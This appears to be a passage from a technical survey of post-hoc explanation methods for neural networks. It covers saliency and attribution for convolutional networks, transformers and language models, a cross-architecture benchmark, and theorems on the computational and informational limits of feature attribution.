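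Grad-CAM avoids most of the backward pass. In a ResNet, only an averaging step and one linear layer separate the last convolutional layer from the class score, whether the network has 18 layers or 152. Stopping the backward pass early can improve the maps from other methods too. *There and Back Again* (2020) compared maps computed at different layers of the same network and found that the earliest layer never gave the best result. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* got its best maps for ResNet-50 by averaging those from the top two layers. But a map from a late layer leaves out more of the computation in a deeper network. Each position in the map can also depend on a wide area of the image, so a bright spot doesn't guarantee that the network used the pixels beneath it.

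Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values do not necessarily give worse explanations as networks grow deeper. Depth could harm these explanations only by changing the function the network learns, and a shallow, wide network that computed the same function would be just as hard to summarise.

The general claim that explanations get worse with depth is too strong for vision networks. Cedro and Chlebus found no consistent gain from larger networks, which is different from a consistent decline. Hesse and colleagues did find a decline within one family of networks, on a measure closer to faithfulness. To measure how much of that decline comes from depth, researchers would need to compare networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters, the same training data and similar accuracy.

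## Do the methods carry over to transformers and language models?

Language models and many recent image networks are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or image patches, and keeps one vector for each token's position. In an attention layer, each position computes a query, a key and a value from its vector. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the average of the values, weighted in this way. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the position's vector instead of replacing it, so after L layers the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream:

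h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + ... + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector (its embedding), and a and m are the outputs of the attention and feedforward steps.

Occlusion and input gradients still work on a transformer because they measure only how the output changes with the input. A word can't change slightly, so for text, software takes the gradient with respect to the word's embedding. Methods that read a map from a late layer are less reliable. Grad-CAM treats each position in a late layer as a place in the image, which is roughly right for a convolutional network. After one attention layer, though, a position can hold information from every other position, so a strong activation at the position of a dog's ear may come from the other side of the image. The residual stream reduces this problem because each position's original vector stays in the sum.

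Some transformers also predict from a token that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The standard vision transformer ViT-B/16 adds this "class token" to the image patches and predicts from its final vector alone. The final patch vectors don't affect the output, so their gradients are zero. This is why Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, had to apply Grad-CAM at the start of the last block of layers instead of at its end.

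### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to work out which input tokens the information at each late position came from. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads' attention weights in layer L into a matrix A_L, in which each row shows how much one position takes from the others. It then mixes this matrix equally with the identity matrix I, to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

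R_L = ½ (A_L + I) R_(L-1), starting from R_0 = I

Suppose the input has two tokens. In every layer, the first position gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to the second, and the second gives 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to itself. Averaging these rows with the identity matrix gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The table shows how much of each position rollout attributes to each input token.

| Layers | First position | Second position |
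|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.17, 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.28, 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.34, 0.66 | 0.33, 0.67 |

After 12 layers, the depth of ViT-B/16, the two positions have almost the same map. This happens because products of matrices without negative entries tend to converge, which also made the positive-only relevance rule insensitive to the class. Real layers have different attention weights, so the convergence is less regular, but depth still makes the rollout maps of different positions more alike.

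In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token therefore receives no information from the others, and its credit under rollout only grows from layer to layer. If the second token splits its attention equally between the two in every layer, rollout gives it 0.75^12, or about 3%, of the credit for its own position after 12 layers. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text. In a question-answering task, rollout located the relevant words with a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two patches, perhaps because of the same restriction on attention.

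Rollout also leaves out much of the computation. It assumes that token identities combine linearly according to the attention weights (*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, 2023). It ignores the values and the feedforward networks, and it gives the same map whichever class the user asks about. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its results as a description of propagation through attention rather than of how the hidden vectors evolve. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout reflects a transformer's routing more closely than gradient-based methods do. That claim is fair, but routing is only part of what determines the output.

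Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, and *AtMan* found attention flow too computationally demanding for large language models.

### Do attention weights explain anything?

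Before attention rollout, many researchers just displayed the attention weights. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued from two experiments that attention "is not explanation". *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) describes the models they used as simple recurrent networks, a design that came before transformers. In the first experiment, attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients. In the second, Jain and Wallace searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them.

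If two tokens have the same value vector, attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9, so the larger weight doesn't identify the more important token. And a token with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if its value vector is zero.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the second experiment had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. The search could therefore use any weights for each input, including ones the trained network would never produce. They also argued that an explanation need not be unique. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarises their position as the view that attention offers one explanation rather than the only one.

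The reply weakens the second experiment, but it doesn't establish that attention weights are faithful in any particular network. Serrano and Smith used a more direct test, removing tokens in order of importance and recording how soon the decision changed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), multiplying each attention weight by its gradient predicted importance better than the weight alone. Other researchers have scaled the weights by the length of the vectors they carry, which deals with the zero-value case. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist.

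Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested attention in modern language models by deleting one sentence at a time from a prompt. Different models distributed attention across the sentences similarly, with a median r² of 0.904 between pairs of open models (1 is perfect agreement). But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how deletions affected another model's answer. Part of this gap may arise because attention weights are never negative, while a deletion can shift the answer in either direction. Even weights that were highest on the influential sentences could therefore have a low correlation with the signed effects.

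### AttnLRP: relevance propagation through attention

Relevance propagation has rules for sums of weighted activations, but in attention the weights are themselves computed from the input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for these steps. When attention multiplies weights A by values V, half of the relevance goes to each. The half on the attention weights then has to pass back through the softmax to the scores Z. AttnLRP approximates the softmax by a linear function around the current input. For the scores of one position, its rule works out as

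R(Zj) = Zj × [ R(Aj) - Aj × Σ R(Ak) ]

where the sum covers all the tokens that the position attends to. The relevance of each score then splits equally between the query and the key that produced it.

For example, scores of 1.1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 1.1 × (1 - 0.75) = 0.275 and the second receives 0. The constant term of the linear approximation absorbs the other 0.725, so the rule doesn't conserve relevance. As a weight approaches 1, the softmax saturates and less relevance reaches the scores. The half of the relevance that went to the values is unaffected.

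These rules apply to ordinary softmax attention. Nishankar and colleagues tested seven transformer-based image networks and could use AttnLRP as published on only one of them, ViT-B/16. They could also use rollout only on ViT-B/16, because the other six have no class token from which to read the map.

### Thirteen methods on eight image networks

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether the best explanation methods for a convolutional network are also the best for transformers. They explained the predictions of eight pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and seven transformers, on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The 13 methods included plain gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion, RISE, LIME, rollout and AttnLRP. They measured faithfulness, localisation, stability under small changes to the image, concentration and computing time.

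The rankings transferred poorly under the pointing game, scored here against a box around the object. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Integrated gradients fell from 0.92 on ResNet-50 to 0.64 on ViT-B/16, barely above the 0.61 that a random pixel scores. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights locations by higher-order derivatives, fell from 0.97 to 0.49. On ViT-B/16 its formula can divide by a number close to zero, which makes the maps erratic.

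Plain Grad-CAM scored much higher, with perfect scores on three transformers. But the boxes were large and usually central, so a map that simply highlighted the middle of the photograph would often count as a hit. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the map that fell inside the object's exact outline. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, the variance-based version of SmoothGrad.

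| Network | How positions exchange information | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention across the whole image | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a shrunken copy of the grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
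| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention (a cheaper formula without softmax) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The three perfect scores drop to between 0.51 and 0.60, so 40% to 49% of each map lies outside the object. VarGrad beats Grad-CAM on three networks and ties on two. But on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, small changes to the image sometimes altered VarGrad's maps enormously.

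The results only partly support the worry about mixing. On EfficientViT, where Grad-CAM fails, the final features vary less across positions than on Swin-B, as expected if every position held similar information. But attention in ViT-B/16 also covers the whole image, and Grad-CAM scores 0.56 on that network, almost the same as on ResNet-50. Mixing across the whole image therefore does not by itself make Grad-CAM fail. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so design may not account for all the differences.

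Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat, and even a blank map would be perfectly stable. Its box score was 0.64, compared with 0.83 for AttnLRP.

The benchmark doesn't show which methods are faithful. On its main faithfulness measure, every average was between -0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The results also depend on implementation. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with different software and 100 images, its average instability was 0.27 instead of 1.94.

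### What is the output of a language model?

An image classifier gives one score per class, and the user picks which score to explain. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A 300-token response takes 300 predictions, each based on the prompt and the response so far. An explanation of the last word may mostly point to the words just before it, which the model also generated.

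An investigator can explain a single token, the probability of the whole response, or the content of one sentence. This choice affects how much access to the model the investigator needs. With a closed model, the investigator may see only the text, and changing the prompt produces a different text rather than a lower score for the original one.

#### The probability of a whole response

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each prompt token by its effect on the probability of a fixed response. Multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given everything before it, gives the probability of the response. The score of prompt token i is

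Ai = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown) ]

A language model needs a specific token at every position, so the method tries every token in the vocabulary at the unknown position. It averages the resulting probabilities, weighting each replacement by its probability under the model given the rest of the prompt. The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to compute weights that also account for the tokens after it.

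Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the response has a probability of 0.4 with the original token and 0.1 with the alternative. If the rest of the prompt makes the original token 25% likely, the average is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.175, and the score is log(0.4/0.175), or about 0.83. If the rest of the prompt made the original token certain, the average would be 0.4 and the score would be 0, however much the response depended on that token. Like conditional Shapley values, these scores measure what a token adds to the information in the other tokens, which may differ from how the model uses it.

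A negative score means other tokens would have made the response more likely. In one prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled answer to a question about a "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence", as the scores suggested, produced a coherent answer, but so did replacing it with the nonsense word "Passentence".

Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models on seven prompts. On six of the models they compared the method with five others, including LIME and occlusion, and it usually did better or about as well on four measures of faithfulness. Seven prompts are too few for a firm ranking, and the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a 40-token prompt would need two million evaluations with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, though averaging over only the most likely replacements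 would reduce this.

#### One token, traced backwards

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LTP, a method that explains one predicted token with one forward and one backward pass. A language model computes a token's raw score as the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for that token. LTP passes this fixed vector back through the layers, treating the attention weights and activations as constants where it can and using linear approximations elsewhere. This produces a target vector at each input position, and LTP takes the dot product of that vector with the input token's embedding as the input token's attribution score. By default, LTP gives half of the weight to the content that the layers carry (such as the values) and half to the parts that control its flow (such as queries and keys).

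To test the scores, they ran versions of the deletion and insertion tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

| Method | Factual recall | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
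| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, average over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | -3.27 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Averaged attention nearly matches LTP on reading comprehension, where the answer is in one short passage, and beats integrated gradients. It does much worse on film reviews, where many words contribute to the sentiment. Attention weights can therefore help to find a passage that contains the answer, even though they did poorly in Chlenski and colleagues' test. Rollout was meant to improve on raw attention but scored lower on all three tasks, and it scored lower than random on factual recall.

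LTP can also score attention heads. Jantsch and colleagues tested this on a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence. LTP's scores for 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured effect of overwriting each head's activation. The rank correlation was 0.39 over all the heads but 0.905 among those with a real effect, so LTP ordered the important heads well and the rest almost arbitrarily. On long reading-comprehension prompts, LTP took 129 seconds, while overwriting the activations one by one took 5,371 seconds. Because LTP explains the raw score of one token, it misses heads that act by lowering the scores of competing tokens.

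#### Sentences, using text alone

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, assume the investigator sees only text. They train a small network on a model's prompts and responses to identify which sentences belong together. They then use it to train a second network, ESCI, to select the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen sentence of the response.

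In the main test, models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Each model then wrote again from the selected sentences alone, and separately from the remaining sentences alone. Each time, another network estimated how strongly the new text implied the original sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.620 with the selected sentences and 0.512 with the remaining ones, a gap of 0.108.

| Way of selecting sentences | Gap, Llama-3.1-8B | Gap, Gemma-2-9B |
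|---|---|---|
| Random | -0.244 | -0.283 |
| Matching words in prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Asking the model that wrote the text | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using text queries | 0.131 | 0.250 |

Rezaee and colleagues say that ESCI does better than asking the model to explain itself. That is true for Llama, but in the Gemma column, the model's own selections had the largest gap. The negative scores for random selection also suggest that the gap depends on how many sentences a method selects. If a method picks two of 15 sentences at random, the other 13 will usually preserve more of the text. A method that selects more sentences therefore has an advantage, whether or not they are the right ones.

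ESCI's main benefit is that it needs fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. LIME needed 1,000 queries per prompt, whereas ESCI needed 20,000 for training and none afterwards, so ESCI uses fewer in total after 20 prompts. But when the researchers compared sentences by similarity of meaning, ESCI was not close to LIME, with gaps for Llama of 0.023 for ESCI and 0.301 for LIME. And since ESCI doesn't query the model about the prompt it is explaining, it can only identify general associations. If the model ignored a relevant sentence on one occasion, ESCI could not detect this.

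### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

An investigator without access to a closed model's weights might study an open model instead, assuming that both work alike. Chlenski and colleagues tested this assumption with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For each yes-or-no question about a passage, they recorded the log-odds of the answer, log P(true) - log P(false), which some commercial services make available. They then deleted each sentence of the passage in turn and recorded the change in the log-odds.

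Across pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. So models that gave similar answers often depended on different parts of the prompt.

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 overstates the difference, though. Two models that both answer most questions correctly will have correlated log-odds for that reason alone. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the figures were 0.498 and 0.428, and among the "false" ones, 0.407 and 0.429. Within each group, agreement about the reasons was about as good as agreement about confidence, and neither was high.

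Some individual explanations did transfer. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. In the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify where its predictions were accurate.

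They also examined where in the network this agreement arises, using five open models with different numbers of layers. They matched layers by relative depth, so that layer 12 of 24 corresponds to layer 16 of 32, and applied each model's final readout to its intermediate vectors. Over roughly the first 55% of the layers, there was little agreement between models on how deleting a sentence changed the answer (r² of at most about 0.08). Agreement rose sharply between 55% and 70% depth and reached about 0.40 at the output. Replacing the readout with a random direction still gave about 0.11 at the output, so some of the agreement is unrelated to the answer.

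Throughout most of the network, the models agreed much better on how far a deletion moved the vector, with an r² of about 0.65 to 0.85. Deleting the same sentences caused large changes in the different models, but those changes affected the answer differently. The low figures for early layers don't prove that the models process the text differently at first, because the final readout may be the wrong way to read those layers. A small test with readouts trained for each layer gave similar results. The figures compare positions within each network, so they don't show that models with more layers agree better.

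The comparison requires the probabilities of the possible answers. The Claude and GPT-5 families don't provide them, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave those models out, and an investigator can't check a stand-in for them this way.

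## Which limits would remain for any post-hoc method?

Researchers can fix many faulty explanation methods by changing a backward rule or a baseline. But some limits follow from theorems that apply to every method of a certain kind, including future ones. Some of these theorems concern the computation needed to find an explanation, and others concern what a reader can infer from it.

### The cost of exact answers

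Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare types of model by how hard it is to answer exact questions about a prediction. Their models take yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no decision. They ask four questions:

- Smallest change: can flipping at most k features change the decision?
- Sufficiency check: if certain features keep their values, does the decision stay the same whatever the others are?
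- Smallest sufficient set: do any k features, or fewer, pass that check?
- Counting: with some features fixed, how many settings of the others does the model accept?

With yes-or-no features and a threshold of 0.5, the small network from the earlier sections (x1 + x2, capped at 1) accepts if either feature is 1. At (1, 1), changing the decision requires flipping both features. Each feature is a sufficient set on its own, because its value of 1 guarantees acceptance whatever the other feature is. With x1 fixed at 0, the network accepts for one of the two values of x2 (x2 = 1).

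| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Sufficiency check | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Counting | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete question, it can quickly check a counterexample. Σ2p-complete questions are harder still, because even checking a proposed sufficient set is coNP-complete. #P-complete questions involve counting solutions, and researchers believe they are the hardest of these. These differences rest on unproved conjectures such as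 P ≠ NP.

Questions about a linear classifier's decisions are easy to answer because each feature contributes separately. Suppose a model accepts when 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 is at least 3, and the input is (1, 1, 1). We can find the smallest change that makes it reject by flipping the features that add most to the total first. Flipping x1 to 0 leaves a total of 3, which is still enough to accept. Flipping x2 as well leaves 1, so the smallest change is two flips.

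Networks are hard to question because they can encode puzzles. Imagine a museum whose corridors meet at junctions, and suppose we want the fewest guards such that every corridor has one at either end. This puzzle, known as vertex cover, is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues turn it into a network, and a simplified version of their construction needs only one hidden layer. Each junction has a feature that is 1 if a guard stands there. For each corridor, between junctions u and v, a hidden neuron computes

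ReLU(1 - xu - xv)

which is 1 if the corridor has no guard and 0 otherwise. The network accepts if these neurons add up to 0. It rejects the input with no guards, and the smallest number of flips that makes it accept is the smallest number of guards. An algorithm that quickly found the smallest change for every network would therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

This is a worst-case result, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has shown that training produces networks that encode such puzzles. It also applies only to exact answers. An algorithm can efficiently approximate the count in the last row of the table for linear classifiers, but under standard assumptions no algorithm can do so for networks in general.

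### Six layers against thirty-six

Since the smallest-change question is already NP-complete with one hidden layer, these classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore use a finer measure, which treats the number of flips, k, as small. Even then, trying every set can be slow. For a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels, trying every set of three pixels takes about 21 trillion queries, and allowing a fourth flip multiplies this by thousands. Some NP-complete problems have faster algorithms than trying every set. The guard puzzle, for example, can be solved in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the map, so a large map is manageable if k is small. Researchers believe that other problems have no such algorithm, and rank them in a hierarchy of increasing difficulty.

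The hierarchy is based on circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1, and its higher levels correspond to deeper circuits. For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the smallest-change question is at least as hard as level t and no harder than level 3t + 7. The question is therefore no higher than level 10 for 6-layer networks (t = 1) and at level 11 or above for 36-layer networks (t = 11). If each level is strictly harder than the one before, 6-layer networks are easier to explain than 36-layer networks, and in general networks with 3t + 3 layers are easier to explain than networks with 9t + 27.

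The theorem gives only narrow support to the view that depth makes explanation harder. It concerns one question, relies on an unproved conjecture about the hierarchy, and applies to networks whose weights have few digits. It doesn't show that a 12-layer network is harder to explain than a 6-layer one. The question is also NP-complete for both shallower and deeper networks, so the theorem compares two hard problems.

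### One prediction or the whole model

An exact question about a whole model can be easier to answer than one about a single prediction. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a set of features as globally sufficient if it determines the decision for every input. In the small network, x1 alone is sufficient at (1, 1), but only x1 and x2 together are globally sufficient.

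| Finding the smallest sufficient set | For one prediction | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| ReLU network | Σ2p-complete | coNP-complete |

The global question is easier for trees and networks because a model has only one minimal globally sufficient set, while a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. To see why there is only one, suppose that S and T are both globally sufficient, and take two inputs that agree on the features S and T share. A third input can match the first on S and the second on T. It must get the same decision as each of them, so the first two inputs get the same decision. The shared features are therefore globally sufficient by themselves. A program can find the minimal set by trying to drop each feature once, in any order.

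For linear classifiers the order is reversed. A program can read each feature's contribution to one prediction from its weight. But whether a feature with a small weight ever changes the decision depends on whether the other weights can add up to almost exactly the threshold, which is another computationally hard problem. As a result, adding hidden layers makes it harder to find the smallest sufficient set for one prediction, but leaves the global version in the same complexity class.

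The global answer may also be less useful. The minimal globally sufficient set contains every feature that can change the decision for at least one input. For an image classifier, that set probably includes nearly every pixel.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that an algorithm can efficiently compute global explanations with provable guarantees even for neural networks, whereas computing the corresponding local explanations remains NP-hard even in highly simplified cases. The paper attributes this difference partly to monotonicity, meaning that adding a feature to a global explanation never makes it worse. If P ≠ NP, the guarantees for global explanations cannot include finding the exact smallest set of features, a problem that Bassan and colleagues proved to be coNP-complete.

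Adding a feature to a local explanation can make it worse. Suppose a model rejects only (1, 0), and we want to explain why it accepts (1, 1). With neither feature fixed, it accepts three of the four inputs. Fixing x1 at 1 leaves two inputs, of which it accepts only one, so the share of accepted inputs falls. A search that adds one feature at a time can therefore go wrong.

### Can a reader predict the model from its attributions?

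*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) asks whether a reader with unlimited computation and exact attributions can tell how the output would respond to a change in a feature. Its main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here requires that, if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

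The following three models use only one feature, x. The input is x = 2 and the baseline is x = 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | Score for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ReLU(x)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B: 2ReLU(x) - 3ReLU(x - 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: ReLU(x) - 2ReLU(x - 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 |

The two properties require the score to equal the output at x = 2 minus the output at x = 0. A and B get the same score, although raising x increases A's output and lowers B's. C gets a score of 0, but its output falls as x rises. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the feature.

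The general proof uses the same freedom. It fixes an arbitrary behaviour of the function near the input, then changes the function further away until the score takes any desired value. This requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a model class containing functions that behave in the chosen way nearby and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can meet the second condition.

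Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on statistical tests. Suppose a reader uses the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the probability of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the probability of recognising the second, each for the model on which the test does worst. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 without looking at the model.

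Models like B may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages over a simple family of models, f(x) = ax^n - x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and x = 1, with a baseline distribution that has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the score is 0.25a - 1, which is positive only if a exceeds 4. The slope is 2a - 1, which is positive if a exceeds 0.5. The score therefore has the wrong sign when a lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

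They also trained networks on eight standard datasets, using ten random seeds for each. They varied individual features to test whether raising or lowering each one increased the output, and how sensitive the output was to it. Someone using SHAP or integrated gradients to answer either question would have done little better than guessing. On simple tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better. On images, no method did much better than guessing. The image result is less damaging because it concerns single pixels, and people usually look at whole regions of a saliency map.

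The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient because it doesn't satisfy completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can perfectly separate sensitive from insensitive features if the change is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend querying the model directly.

### What does an explanation rule out?

A gradient is reliable about very small changes, but does it reveal anything about the model's predictions at other points? Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, conjecture that useful local explanations can exist for every input only if the function is already simple. They revised their definition of "informative" in 2026 and retitled the paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

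Before seeing an explanation, the reader knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and knows its prediction at one point. Under the revised definition, an explanation is informative if it can rule out at least one previously possible combination of predictions on a finite random sample of other points.

For example, suppose that f(0) = 0 and the slope is always between -10 and 10. Then f(0.1) could be anywhere between -1 and 1. Suppose we also know that the slope at 0 is exactly 1. If the slope can change arbitrarily fast, this doesn't narrow the range, because the function can turn away immediately. If the slope can change by at most 2 per unit of x, f(0.1) must lie between 0.09 and 0.11.

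Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several kinds of explanation, including anchors. An anchor is a rule with a stated reliability, such as "if income is above 50,000 and there are no debts, the model accepts".

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded gradients | Functions with bounded gradients that change at a limited rate |
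| SHAP, filling in features independently | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Some input that gets a different decision | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees with a depth limit |
| The nearest such input | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

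With independent filling-in, Shapley values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. Some of these points are far from the input, which makes the SHAP result surprising. But when features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such a point. A deep tree can therefore produce the required Shapley values by adjusting its outputs in thin slices around those points, while still making any predictions on the sample.

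Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, except for overlapping anchors. This result matters for people who average SHAP values over many inputs to understand a whole model.

Some explanations remain informative even for complicated functions because they guarantee the decision throughout a region. An anchor without exceptions describes a region where the decision never changes, and the nearest input with a different decision shows that every closer input gets the same decision as the original. But these guarantees are hard to compute. With yes-or-no features, an anchor without exceptions is a sufficient set, and checking sufficiency for a network is coNP-complete. Finding the nearest input with a different decision is the smallest-change problem. Software usually searches for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest,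 so the result doesn't guarantee that closer inputs get the same decision.

These results apply to tabular data, and "ruling out" means ruling out with certainty. An explanation could still make some functions much less probable, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data.

The theorems for arbitrarily deep trees or all differentiable functions don't settle what an explanation reveals about one particular architecture, because a real network has a fixed size and can't match every possible set of predictions on a large enough sample. Even a proof that an explanation is informative may mean little in practice. SHAP values for trees of depth 20 are technically informative because such a tree can have only 1,048,576 different outputs, but the proof needs a sample of more than a million points.

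Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish more information alongside an explanation, such as a limit on how fast the model's gradient changes or a guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

### Two interchangeable features

Another limit arises when several models fit the data equally well. Two features are collinear when they are strongly correlated, like two thermometers in the same room. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear features by overall importance can have all three of these properties:

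- Faithful: if a model relies more on one feature than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This is different from the completeness of attribution scores.

Suppose two thermometers always agree, and one model uses only the first while another uses only the second. The models make identical predictions on all the data. A faithful ranking must place the thermometer a model uses above the one it ignores. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't declare a tie, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

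The two thermometers can give different readings, as long as swapping them leaves the statistics of the data unchanged. For any model that relies more on the first thermometer, swapping its two inputs produces a model that is just as accurate on average but relies more on the second. In an ordinary neural network, exchanging two sets of input weights always achieves this swap.

Caraker and colleagues report that feature importance rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained models with different random seeds. They find that averaging importance scores across at least 25 models reduces ranking reversals to below 1%, though this changes the explanation and not the deployed model. Interchangeable features then tend towards a tie, so the ranking is stable but no longer orders every pair of features.

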